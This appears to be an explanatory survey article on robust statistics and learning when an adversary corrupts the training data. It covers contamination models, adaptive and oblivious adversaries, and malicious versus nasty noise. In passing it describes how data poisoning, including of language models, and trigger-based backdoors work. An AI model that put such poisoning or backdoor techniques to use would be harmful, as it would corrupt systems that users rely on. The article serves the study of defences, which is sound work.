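# Robust learning when an adversary distorts the training data

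## What does it mean to learn well from data someone has tampered with?

Robust learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with data an adversary may have altered. A learning procedure takes a dataset and returns an estimate, which might be the average of some measurements or the full set of weights of a language model. The usual theory assumes the data come from the source they seem to come from. Robust learning drops that assumption and studies how close the estimate can stay to the one untouched data would have given.

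Altering training data on purpose is called data poisoning. It is a practical worry mostly because developers fill large datasets from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, so an outsider can plant corrupted material and wait for someone to collect it (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*). One of the paper's examples is SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages marked as spam or legitimate. Without breaking into any system, an attacker sends spam padded with words that are common in ordinary mail. The recipient correctly marks these messages as spam, the filter raises the spam score of the ordinary words, and legitimate mail starts to land in the junk folder. This attack makes the filter less accurate overall, while others aim to cause a single mistake, such as making a speech recogniser mishear one particular person saying one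 particular digit.

A poisoning attack changes the model itself by tampering with its training data. The model can then give wrong answers even on inputs nobody has altered, and screening the inputs afterwards does not repair it. In a test-time attack, or evasion attack, the training data are clean and the model stays the same, but the attacker alters an input to cause a wrong answer. For example, a change to a photograph too small to see can make a trained image classifier mislabel it. Some attacks require tampering with both the training data and an input. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned data train the model to react to a trigger, which the attacker later puts into an input.

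### The framework

The true dataset, $D$, is the one the learner would have received had nobody interfered. It can still be small, noisy or unrepresentative. The adversary applies a distortion function $A$ to $D$, and the learner receives the observed dataset $D' = A(D)$.

Next comes a standard of success. The ideal estimator $T$ is the procedure one would run on $D$ if one had it, say an average, a least-squares fit or an entire training run. Its output $T(D)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the model. The learner $L$ has only $D'$ to work on, and returns $L(D')$. Nothing requires $L$ to be the same procedure as $T$, and usually it had better not be. A distance guarantee is then a statement of this form:

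$$\operatorname{dist}\big(L(A(D)),\,T(D)\big)\;\le\;\delta\qquad\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack family, the set of distortion functions the adversary might use. The adversary picks the worst $A$ in the family after $L$ is fixed, normally with full knowledge of $L$. A defence that has only been shown to withstand the attacks its designer tried does not have a guarantee in this sense.

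The family also has to leave something out. If it contained every function, it would contain the one that throws $D$ away and hands over the same list of zeros each time, and then $D'$ would carry no information about $D$ at all. So the adversary gets a budget, most often a number or a fraction of data points to change. (Adversaries differ in other ways too, for instance in whether they see the sample before corrupting it.)

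The learner has to reason backwards from $D'$. The candidate set consists of all datasets that some attack in the family could have turned into $D'$. The true dataset is one of them, but the learner cannot tell which, so the distance between the ideal estimates on different candidates limits the accuracy of every learner.

### Five numbers

Suppose the true dataset is 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, and the goal is to estimate its mean, which is 3. The median (the middle value once the numbers are in order) is also 3. An adversary who can change only one point replaces the 4 with 104. This raises the mean to 23, so a learner that uses the mean is off by 20, while a learner that uses the median has no error because the median is still 3.

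The damage to the mean can grow without limit, because changing one point from $x$ to $x'$ moves the mean of five numbers by $(x'-x)/5$, and the adversary chooses $x'$. No single replacement in this dataset changes the median, and two can move it only slightly. Turning two of the 3s into 104s gives 2, 3, 4, 104, 104, with median 4, and turning them into large negative numbers gives a median of 2. With three replacements, the adversary controls a majority of the points and can put the median anywhere.

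Ke and Avella Medina (2026) name these quantities in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*. The *m*-sensitivity of an estimator at a dataset is the largest shift in the estimate that can be caused by changing at most *m* points. For the median of this dataset, it is 0 when *m* = 1, 1 when *m* = 2, and infinite when *m* = 3. For the mean, it is already infinite when *m* = 1. The threshold breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data an adversary must change to move the estimate by a given amount. Here, the adversary must change two fifths of the data to move the median by 1 and three fifths to move it by 20, but only one fifth to move the mean by either amount.

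The example favors the median because the true dataset is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal. If the last number had really been 14, the ideal estimate would have been 5, and the median would have been off by 2 even without an adversary. A learner that receives 2, 3, 3, 3, 104 cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the 104 is false. If it is genuine, the ideal estimate is 23 and the median is off by 20. A guarantee about the mean therefore requires both a budget on the attack and an assumption about the true dataset, such as a limit on how spread out it is.

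### Where the framework comes from

This framework, with $A$, $T$ and $L$ as separate objects and distance to $T(D)$ as the goal, is an abstraction of several literatures that each contain some of its pieces. No single paper seems to set it out in exactly this form. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, define an adversary as a (possibly randomised) function that takes a clean dataset and returns a corrupted one of the same size to the learner, which is exactly $D' = A(D)$. But they judge the result by its errors and unfairness on the underlying population, not by its distance to $T(D)$. Ke and Avella Medina do measure the distance between two estimates, but they use a single estimator as both $L$ and $T$, and they start from the observed dataset, whereas the framework starts from an unseen clean one. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*,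 van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) apply the corruption to the distribution that the data come from rather than to the dataset.

### Two benchmarks

These differences matter because the error in a guarantee can be measured against either the ideal estimate $T(D)$ or the true parameter $\theta^*$ of the population from which $D$ is sampled. If $D$ holds the heights of a thousand people from one country, $T(D)$ is their average height and $\theta^*$ is the average height of everybody in the country.

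The triangle inequality (going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly) connects them:

$$\|L(D')-\theta^*\|\;\le\;\|L(D')-T(D)\|\;+\;\|T(D)-\theta^*\|.$$

On the right, $\|L(D')-T(D)\|$ is the gap from the ideal estimate, which measures the adversary's harm. The remaining term is sampling error, which would be present even without an adversary. The same inequality with the roles exchanged bounds the distance to $T(D)$ by the distance to $\theta^*$ plus the sampling error. So a guarantee against one benchmark always yields a guarantee against the other, with the sampling error added to the bound.

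For the mean of $n$ independent draws in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sampling error is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 draws of a single number, the error is 0.01, and a theorem's choice of benchmark will rarely matter. With 10,000 draws in 10,000 dimensions, it is 1, and converting from one benchmark to the other may add more error than the attack did.

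Proofs often use both the ideal estimate, computed from the clean sample, and the true parameter. In *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT lecture on robust statistics, Bahng and Zhang (2026) first show that the average of a repaired sample is close to the average of the clean sample, then use this to show that it is close to the true mean. A footnote deals with the possibility that the clean sample is, by bad luck, more spread out than its population. Experimenters tend to compare against the ideal estimate, because when they do the poisoning themselves they also have the clean data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) train a poisoned language model and a clean one with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. They then report how much worse the poisoned model predicts clean text that neither model saw in training. (This compares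 performance, whereas the framework compares parameters.) In the mathematical half of the paper, they invent a population with a known $\theta^*$ and measure against that true parameter. Learning theorists also mostly measure against the population. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), the learner's score is its expected error on a fresh example from the population.

The advantage of the ideal estimate is that it makes sense even when the data are not a random sample of anything, which is arguably true of text from the web. Its weakness is that it does not guarantee that $T(D)$ itself is accurate. If the true dataset was misleading, a learner that meets its guarantee perfectly will be wrong by about as much as $T(D)$ is.

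### "Byzantine"

Much of this literature describes the adversary's share of the data as Byzantine. The word comes from a story that the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease told in 1982 about Byzantine generals besieging a city. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a researcher in distributed machine learning, retells it with three generals in Future of Life Institute's *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), a podcast interview. General A wants to attack and General B wants to retreat. General C, whom the city has bribed, tells A "attack" and tells B "retreat". A and B each count two votes for their own plan, so A attacks alone. Comparing messages does not help, because if B says that C told him something different, A cannot tell whether B or C is lying. Agreement is impossible in this setting once a third of the generals are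 traitors.

A Byzantine participant is one that may do anything, including whatever does the most harm, and may send different messages to different participants. A crashed computer is a much milder problem because it only stops responding. In machine learning, the participants are usually computers that share the work of training a model. Each sends a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which its own data would move the model's parameters, to a central server that averages the gradients. El Mhamdi compares the danger to a billionaire walking into a room of poorly paid academics, which makes everyone in the room rich on average. One Byzantine computer can distort the average gradient in the same way.

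Robustness in this setting has a definition that comes very near the framework, with $L$ and $T$ properly separate. Suppose $n$ senders each submit a vector and up to $f$ of them, fewer than half, may be Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines a rule $F$ for combining the vectors as $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ senders,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

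where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over the group. Nobody knows which senders are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be the honest one. The permitted error grows with the spread within the group.

The five reports 2, 3, 3, 3 and 104, with at most one liar among the senders, show how the guarantee works when $F$ is the median. If 104 is the lie, the honest average is 2.75 and the median misses it by 0.25. If the 2 is the lie, the honest average is 28.25 and the median misses it by 25.25. In both cases the squared error is exactly a third of the honest group's average squared deviation, so $\kappa = 1/3$ covers both. The guarantee accommodates a genuine 104 by allowing a large error when the honest inputs disagree a lot, so it is less useful the more they differ.

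### From gross errors to hacked data

The statisticians who founded the subject around 1960 were concerned with misread instruments and copying errors, and adversaries came later. In a 1960 paper on contaminated distributions, John Tukey examined what happens to standard estimates when a small part of a sample comes from a wider distribution than the rest. In 1964 Peter Huber allowed the contamination to be arbitrary. In his model, the data come from $(1-\varepsilon)F_0+\varepsilon H$, where $F_0$ is the assumed distribution, $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction and $H$ can be any distribution. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) shows that if $F_0$ has mean zero, the mixture's mean is $\varepsilon$ times the mean of $H$, which can be arbitrarily large however small $\varepsilon$ is. Huber looked for estimators with the best worst-case performance.

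Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in work of 1968 and 1971. It is roughly the fraction of bad data at which an estimator can go arbitrarily wrong. David Donoho and Huber defined a finite-sample version in 1983. The breakdown point of the mean is essentially zero, and the highest achievable value is about one half, since beyond that the bad data could be mistaken for the good. These definitions don't require an adversary. Bahng and Zhang show why mathematics developed for adversaries also applies to the older problem of inaccurate assumptions. When the assumed distribution is slightly wrong, the sample looks just like one from the assumed distribution in which somebody has swapped a few points, so a learner that withstands the swaps also withstands the wrong assumption.

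Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In Leslie Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, the adversary gains control of each training example with some fixed probability, independently of the others. It may replace the examples it controls with anything, and it knows the learning algorithm and the rest of the data. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li worked out much of what is and isn't learnable under this model. By 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues were poisoning the training data of support vector machines, then a standard kind of classifier.

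*A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* (Hoang, 2018; revised 2020) brought this concern to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend. The roadmap splits a morally acceptable AI system into five components with human names. "Steve" collects data, "Dave" infers the likely state of the world from them, "Charlie" scores how desirable that state is, "Bob" turns the scores into rewards, and "Alice" acts. Because Alice's decisions may affect a great many people, many will have reason to feed Steve false data. Hoang concludes that Dave must expect deliberately biased or hacked data and check sources against one another, as a good journalist does.

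Hoang proposes using Bayes' rule for this. A prior is the probability one gives a hypothesis before looking at the data. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the data. Suppose that someone tampers with one dataset in a hundred, and that a number above 100 appears in one in ten tampered datasets but only one in 100,000 untampered ones. If a dataset contains such a number, the product for tampering is $0.01\times0.1=0.001$ and the product for no tampering is about $0.00001$, so the odds are roughly a hundred to one that someone tampered with it.

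In Hoang's roadmap, each hypothesis is a whole theory of the world, and some include the claim that part of the data is false. Hoang advises never believing any one of them completely, but the roadmap doesn't define a family of attacks, estimate how likely each kind of hacking is, or bound how wrong Dave could be. *Secure Estimation under Causative Attacks* (2018) is more specific on a smaller problem. It assigns one prior probability to "no attack" and another to each set of measurements the attacker might have compromised. Byzantine Bayesian learning extends this idea to distortion functions in general. It treats the attack as another unknown with its own prior, and the learner infers the attack and the model together.

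## What can the attacker do to the data?

An adversary might be able to add invented points to a dataset, delete genuine points, or shift every measurement slightly. Researchers have defined a separate model for each of these abilities, and some models have several names. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) describes most of these models in one framework, which specifies how much each change counts toward a limit on the adversary's changes.

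### A price for every change

A cost function $\rho(x,y)$ gives the price of turning the data point $x$ into $y$. Leaving a point alone is free, so $\rho(x,x)=0$. No price is negative, and an infinite price means that the adversary may not make that change at all. If the true dataset $D$ consists of the points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the adversary may hand over any $D'=(x_1',\dots,x_n')$ for which

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho(x_i,x_i')\;\le\;1.$$

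The budget is always 1, and the prices determine how much it buys.

Suppose every change counts as $1/\eta$, whatever its size, and the adversary's budget is an average of 1 per data point. Then $k$ changes to $n$ points average $k/(\eta n)$, so the adversary can replace at most a fraction $\eta$ of the points. This is called strong contamination. With the numbers 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and $\eta=1/5$, each change counts as 5, so changing the 4 to 104 uses the whole budget, as does changing it to 5. A fraction may not be the right kind of budget for poisoning a language model.

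In supervised learning, each point has an input (say, an email) and a label (spam or legitimate), so label changes need their own cost. If changing a label costs $1/\eta$ and changing an input has infinite cost, the adversary can mislabel a fraction $\eta$ of the emails but cannot write any. The SpamBayes attacker could instead write emails, which the recipients then labelled correctly.

Deletion and addition change the number of points, but the formula compares datasets of equal size, so Blanc and Valiant use a blank symbol to keep the size fixed. An adversary who deletes can turn any point into a blank at cost $1/\eta$, and can make no other change. For an adversary who adds, about a fraction $\eta$ of the dataset's entries start as blanks. Filling a blank has zero cost and changing a genuine point has infinite cost, so the adversary can add only as many points as there are blanks. A replacement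 is a deletion followed by an addition, so an adversary who can replace points has both powers.

All these adversaries leave most of the data untouched if $\eta$ is small. A miscalibrated scale that adds ten grams to every reading changes all of the data, and if every changed point counted equally, however small the change, this would count as replacing the whole dataset. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) studies this kind of corruption as well as replacement. It measures this kind by Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one has to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. Setting $\rho(x,y)=\|x-y\|/s$ adds this adversary to the list, where $s$ is the largest average movement it is allowed.

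Because the limit applies to the average distance moved, the adversary can move every point a little or a few points a long way. With $s=1$, the numbers 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 can become 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 or 2, 3, 3, 3, 9. Both attacks raise the mean from 3 to 4, and no attack within the limit can move it further, so estimating a mean under Wasserstein corruption is trivial. The average square is harder to estimate. It starts at 9.4, and the first attack raises it to 16.4 and the second to 22.4. In a dataset of $n$ points, the adversary can move a single point a distance $ns$ further from zero, which adds at least $ns^2$ to the average square, an amount that grows without limit as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues therefore concentrate on second moments (averages of squares and products) and on linear regression, and they need assumptions about how often the true distribution produces extreme values.

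### Before or after seeing the sample

Limits on how much the adversary can distort the data don't specify when it must choose the distortion. An adaptive adversary chooses after seeing the sample, while an oblivious adversary must choose before the sample is drawn.

For the formal definitions, let $P$ be the distribution of the population, and fix some failure that the learner wants to avoid, such as an estimate more than $\delta$ away from the true parameter. The adaptive adversary waits for $D$, which consists of $n$ independent draws from $P$, and then picks the worst $D'$ it can afford. Its chance of making the learner fail is

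$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim P^n}\Big[\max_{D'\text{ affordable from }D}\mathbf 1\{L(D')\text{ fails}\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the learner fails and 0 otherwise. The oblivious adversary picks a corrupted population $P'$, and the learner gets $n$ independent draws from that. It can afford $P'$ if there is a way of drawing $x$ from $P$ and $x'$ from $P'$ together, as a pair, so that the expected price $\mathbb{E}[\rho(x,x')]$ is at most 1. Its chance of success is

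$$\max_{P'\text{ affordable from }P}\;\Pr_{D'\sim (P')^n}\big[L(D')\text{ fails}\big].$$

In the adaptive formula, the maximum is inside the average, so the attack can depend on the sample drawn. In the oblivious formula, the maximum is outside, so the adversary must choose the attack before seeing the sample. For example, the oblivious adversary could fix a rule for each possible value, such as leaving a 3 alone and changing a 4 to 104 with probability one half, and then apply the rule to every point separately.

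With the flat price $1/\eta$, the oblivious adversary can afford $P'$ exactly when the paired draws differ with probability at most $\eta$. This is the same as a total variation distance of at most $\eta$, meaning that no event has probabilities under $P$ and $P'$ that differ by more than $\eta$. The other price lists also have an oblivious and an adaptive version:

| The adversary can | Oblivious version | Adaptive version |
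|---|---|---|
| replace points | total-variation contamination | strong contamination, or nasty noise |
| change labels | agnostic noise | nasty classification noise |
| delete points | draws from $P$ given an event of probability at least $1-\eta$ | removal of up to $\eta n$ points from the sample |
| add points | Huber contamination, $(1-\eta)P+\eta H$ | addition of $\eta n$ points to a clean sample |
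| shift points | Wasserstein corruption of the population | Wasserstein corruption of the sample |

An adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one by applying the same rule to each point. But the oblivious budget holds only on average, so in some samples the rule may change more points than the adaptive budget allows. Blanc and Valiant show that restoring $5\sqrt m$ of the $m$ points, a negligible share of a large sample, is enough on average to bring the attack back within budget. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the adaptive adversary's budget vary as it would under random sampling.

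### What seeing the sample is worth

The converse is much less obvious, since seeing the sample looks like a large advantage. Blanc and Valiant prove that a learner can cancel almost all of it by collecting more data than it needs and throwing most of them away at random. Let $L$ be a learner that takes $n$ points, and let $L'$ be the learner that collects $m$ points, picks $n$ of them uniformly at random, and runs $L$ on those. If

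$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln\deg)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

that is, a large enough constant times the fraction in brackets, then the oblivious adversary's chance of making $L$ fail and the adaptive adversary's chance of making $L'$ fail differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for every population and every cost function of finite degree. The degree, $\deg$, is the largest number of values that any one point can take at a finite price, counting the value it already has. For deletion the degree is 2, because a point can only stay or go, and it is also 2 for changes between two labels. For replacement it is the number of possible data points, so if each point takes up $b$ bits, $\ln\deg$ is about $0.7b$.

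$L'$ runs about as fast as $L$ but needs far more data. With $n=1000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a degree of 2, the fraction comes to about $5\times10^{15}$ points. The theorem is therefore more useful for working out which tasks are possible than as a practical method, although Blanc and Valiant do suggest that practitioners try subsampling when they can't tell which adversary they face. They also conclude that hiding a dataset from the adversary gives little more robustness than publishing it, though this holds only for someone who can collect that much more data.

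The theorem covers failures that can be defined from the population and the learner's output, such as an estimate more than $\delta$ from the population mean. It doesn't cover an estimate more than $\delta$ from the average of the clean sample, because that failure also depends on $D$. Bounding the distance to the ideal estimate $T(D)$ therefore requires the triangle inequality again, which adds the sampling error of the clean data to the bound. With $m$ clean points, this error is tiny.

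To see why discarding data helps, suppose $P$ is a fair coin with results 0 and 1, and the adversary can change half of the points. An adaptive adversary looks at the sample and changes every point that has the less common result. The learner then receives either all 0s or all 1s, each with probability one half. No single oblivious attack can do this, because its draws are independent, and independent draws always agree only if they always have the same value. But an oblivious adversary could choose beforehand, with equal probability, between changing every 0 to 1 and changing every 1 to 0. Each attack changes half of the population, which is within budget, and the random choice reproduces the adaptive attack exactly. A learner that withstands both oblivious attacks also withstands a random choice between them, and therefore withstands the adaptive attack.

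Blanc and Valiant show that after subsampling, some random mixture of oblivious attacks always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the adaptive one. To find it, they split the adaptive adversary's possible outputs into cases. Within a typical case, $n$ randomly picked points have to be nearly independent, and the distribution they come from has to be one that an oblivious adversary could afford. If there is only one case, the points may be far from independent, as in the coin example. If every possible corrupted dataset is a case of its own, then $n$ random picks from its $m$ points are nearly independent, but the distribution may be unaffordable. (When $P$ is uniform over a trillion values, no cheap corruption can squeeze it onto a thousand of them.)

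The pinning lemma offers a good compromise. Revealing the values of $k$ randomly chosen points makes most small groups of the remaining points nearly independent. In the coin example, one revealed point is enough because it determines all the others. In general, the remaining dependence is about $n\sqrt{\ln\deg/k}$, which falls to $\varepsilon$ when $k$ is about $n^2\ln\deg/\varepsilon^2$. Revealing $k$ points effectively creates about $\deg^k$ cases, so the distributions can miss the oblivious budget by about $n\sqrt{k\ln\deg/m}$. Substituting the value of $k$ and requiring this error to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives $m\approx n^4(\ln\deg)^2/\varepsilon^4$.

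Some of the extra data is unavoidable. Suppose the population is uniform over an unknown set of whole numbers between 1 and $M$, and the task is to estimate the size of the set to within a constant factor. The learner can look for repeats. Among 500 draws from 10,000 equally likely values there are about 12 matching pairs on average, while 500 draws from a million values usually contain none. An oblivious adversary who deletes half of the population can't hide the repeats, because shrinking the set makes them more common, so about $\sqrt M$ draws are enough. An adaptive adversary who can delete half of the sample can remove the repeats. The remaining distinct numbers reveal very little about the size of the set, so the learner needs on the order of $M$ draws, up to logarithmic factors.

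That is a quadratic gap for an adversary of degree 2. Together with the theorem, it shows that the necessary power of $n$ is between 2 and 4. There is also a gap when the adversary adds points. Blanc and Valiant cite a 2023 result that testing the mean of a Gaussian distribution takes $n$ samples against the oblivious adversary and at least about $n^{4/3}$ against the adaptive one.

The dependence on the degree is harder to judge. Blanc and Valiant show that subsampling needs $m$ to be at least about $n\ln\deg$ for the usual adversaries, but another method might work with a smaller $m$. If the degree is infinite, the equivalence can fail. In 2025 Tosca Lechner, Alex Bie and Gautam Kamath constructed a task that can be solved with a finite sample when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not when an adaptive one does. Computers store data to finite precision, so this failure matters more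 in theory than in practice.

### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Learning theorists have long worked with two adversaries that look very similar. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares them in classification, where an unknown rule labels every input $+1$ or $-1$ and the learner has to find a rule that agrees with it on most new inputs.

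Under malicious noise, Valiant's model from 1985, the adversary gains control of each example with probability $\eta$, the noise rate. In the standard version, the adversary chooses the contents of these examples one by one, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and picks which examples to corrupt. The number of corrupted examples follows the same distribution in both models.

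The difference between the two adversaries is minor if the learner has unlimited computing time. The learner can then search every candidate rule for the one that best fits the corrupted sample, and its error will be of order $\eta$ against either adversary. The difference can matter more for efficient learners, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Suppose first that the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. Then any efficient learner with error $\epsilon_0$ under malicious noise can be converted into an efficient learner with error about $1.01(\epsilon_0(1-\eta)+\eta)$ under nasty noise of the same rate. With $\eta=0.05$ and $\epsilon_0=0.06$, the new bound is 0.108, so the equivalence allows the error to nearly double in this case. The best achievable errors under the two kinds of noise differ by about as much. A 1993 method of Kearns and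 Li turns an efficient learner that needs $m$ clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of about $(\log m)/m$. By the equivalence, an analogous result now holds for nasty noise.

The proof splits nasty noise into removals and additions. The learner already withstands malicious noise, which is essentially addition, so it can handle the additions. Removing examples is the same as drawing the remaining ones from a different distribution of inputs, and this learner works for every distribution. This argument covers an oblivious version of nasty noise, and the proof then uses subsampling to handle the adaptive version.

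With subsampling, the required sample size grows quickly as the allowed probability of failure shrinks. The usual remedy is to train on several separate batches of data and keep the model that does best on a further batch. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the batches at once and can coordinate its corruptions across them. They therefore had to devise a replacement.

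If the learner only has to handle one fixed distribution of inputs, such as the uniform one, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any factor $r$, Blanc and colleagues construct a set of rules and a rate $\eta$ such that an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate $\eta$, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% under nasty noise at rate $\eta/r$. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

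The construction hides a secret key in the data. On some inputs, the labels encode a codeword that the learner can decode to get the key, with each bit repeated across many inputs. On the other inputs, the labels look random to anyone without the key. The codewords are mostly 0s, and the nasty adversary changes the few 1s to 0s, so the learner sees only 0s whatever the key is.

The malicious adversary can't choose which genuine examples disappear, so it can't remove the evidence that a bit is 1. It can add false examples that give the same input the label for 0, but then the learner finds both labels, detects the tampering, and treats the bit as missing. The code lets the learner recover a short list of candidate codewords even when many bits are missing, and the learner tests these candidates on the remaining inputs to find the right one.

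So this learner benefits from contradictions. Many others ignore them, meaning that their output doesn't change if the sample gains two examples with the same input and opposite labels. For these algorithms the gap shrinks to a factor of two. If one of them withstands malicious noise at rate $\eta$ on some distribution, one can convert it into an efficient learner that withstands nasty noise at any given rate below $\eta/2$ on the same distribution. This works because a malicious adversary can imitate a replacement with two additions. One contradicts the genuine example, so that the learner ignores both, and the other is the false example. Blanc and colleagues also prove, again assuming one-way functions, that this factor can't be improved. They leave open whether ignoring contradictions is a handicap on any natural problem, as opposed to one built for the purpose.

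The arbitrarily large gap between malicious and nasty noise is consistent with the equivalence of adaptive and oblivious adversaries, because that equivalence holds between adversaries that can make the same kinds of changes to the data. Malicious noise counts as addition by an adversary that sees only part of the sample, so it is at least as strong as oblivious addition and no stronger than adaptive addition. Since those two are equivalent, Blanc and Valiant conclude that malicious noise is equivalent to both. Nasty noise is adaptive replacement, in which the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. Seeing the rest of the sample would help the malicious adversary very little against a learner with plenty of data, but being able to choose which genuine examples to remove can make it far harder to withstand. Someone protecting a dataset should therefore probably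 worry less about whether attackers can read the data than about whether they can remove or overwrite it.

### Random distortions

An oblivious adversary's rule may involve chance, which a Markov kernel can express but an ordinary function can't. The kernel assigns to each point $x$ a probability distribution over the points that $x$ might turn into. Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that ordinary functions are a special case, since a function $f$ corresponds to the kernel that turns $x$ into $f(x)$ with probability 1.

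In *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023) model corruptions as kernels and classify them by what they depend on (the input, the label or both) and what they change. If one class is mislabelled more often than another, the kernel depends on the label and changes the label. If an adversary alters a photograph based on its content and its correct label, the kernel depends on both the input and the label and changes the input.

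Their worked example is about predicting whether people will commit another crime. The data record rearrests, and the police don't catch everyone. Suppose they miss one in ten black reoffenders and one in five white reoffenders, and never arrest anyone who hasn't reoffended. If half of each group reoffends, the rearrest rates in the data will be 45% for black people and 40% for white people. No deterministic rule based on race and true outcome could produce these figures, because it would have to record either all white reoffenders as rearrested or none. But anyone who knows the kernel can undo its effect on the population, since 45% divided by 0.9 and 40% divided by 0.8 both give 50%.

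A learner that knows the corruption kernel is in a far better position than one that knows only the adversary's budget. Iacovissi and colleagues assume the kernel is known for most of their analysis. Even then, correcting for the corruption works better for labels than for inputs. If only the labels are corrupted, the learner can compensate by adjusting the loss function, the score that training tries to minimise. If the inputs are corrupted, adjusting a loss that depends only on the model's prediction and the label may not be enough, and the correction has to take account of the whole model.

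Iacovissi and colleagues prove that their typology is exhaustive, in the sense that for any clean distribution and any corrupted one, some kernel turns the first into the second. This is weaker than it sounds, because a kernel that ignores the true point and draws a fresh one from the corrupted distribution always does this, and it rarely describes what happened. Different kernels can also produce the same distribution. For example, leaving the results of a fair coin alone and reversing all of them give the same distribution, though reversing them makes every record false.

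Selection bias is also hard to describe with a kernel. If a survey loses half of its replies from city dwellers, the share of replies from country dwellers rises, even though those replies haven't changed. The usual definition gives some points more weight than others, and Iacovissi and colleagues show that no kernel can do this. The blank symbol from Blanc and Valiant's framework helps, because a kernel can turn each city reply into a blank with probability one half, and the analyst then ignores the blanks.

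The more serious limit is that these kernels act on the population one point at a time. They can describe an oblivious adversary, but not one who looks at all the coin tosses and changes the minority, because whether that adversary changes a toss depends on the others. To describe that adversary, we need a kernel that takes the whole dataset $D$ and returns a random $D'$. Using such a kernel amounts to choosing a distortion function at random, which doesn't make the worst case any worse. If the learner's expected error stays below some bound for every distortion function in the attack family, it also stays below that bound for any random choice among them. A budget only determines which observed datasets are possible, but a kernel also gives the probability of each one given the true dataset, which Bayes' rule requires.

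## In what distance should closeness to the ideal estimate be measured?

The same attack can look harmless in one distance and severe in another. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of data with 10,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, by taking the median of each coordinate separately. An adversary who replaces 1% of a large dataset with points that are far out in every coordinate shifts each median by about 0.01. The error is then about 0.01 if only the worst coordinate counts, but about $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$ in straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate errors.

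### Four ways to compare two models

Write $\hat w=L(D')$ for the learner's parameters and $w=T(D)$ for the ideal ones. The straight-line distance between them is

$$\|\hat w-w\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j(\hat w_j-w_j)^2}.$$

This is the usual yardstick in work on estimating means, according to Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, a survey that applies it to the distance from the true mean. It makes sense when the parameters are what one wants to know. If the model is a tool for making predictions, one may care more about its excess loss on the true data,

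$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(\hat w;z_i)-\ell(w;z_i)\big],$$

where $\ell(w;z)$ is the loss of the model with parameters $w$ on the data point $z$. For a least-squares fit, this equals the average of $((\hat w-w)\cdot x_i)^2$ over the true inputs $x_i$, which is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

Suppose a café predicts its ice cream sales from two thermometers hanging side by side, whose readings typically differ by 0.01 degrees. The ideal weights on the two readings are 3 and 0, but a poisoned dataset produces the weights −7 and 10. The parameter distance is about 14, nearly five times the length of the ideal weight vector. Yet when the thermometers read 20 and 20.01, the ideal model predicts 60 sales and the poisoned one predicts 60.1. The excess loss is only about 0.01.

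This attack matters if later inputs stop resembling the true data. If the second thermometer breaks and reads 0, the ideal model still predicts 60, but the poisoned one predicts −140. For linear models, the difference between two predictions on an input $x$ is at most $\|\hat w-w\|\,\|x\|$, so a small parameter distance keeps the predictions close on every input of moderate size, while a small excess loss does so only on inputs that resemble the true data.

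Nearby parameters can also give opposite answers. Suppose a spam filter multiplies the number of exclamation marks in an email by a weight and calls the email spam if the result is positive. The weights 0.001 and −0.001 are only 0.002 apart, but the two filters disagree about every email that contains an exclamation mark. For classifiers it is often more useful to measure the probability of disagreement on a new input,

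$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[h_{\hat w}(x)\ne h_w(x)\big],$$

where $h_w(x)$ is the label that the model with parameters $w$ gives to $x$. The error rates of two classifiers can't differ by more than this probability, though they can be much closer. If two filters each misfile 5% of the mail, but not the same 5%, they are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of it.

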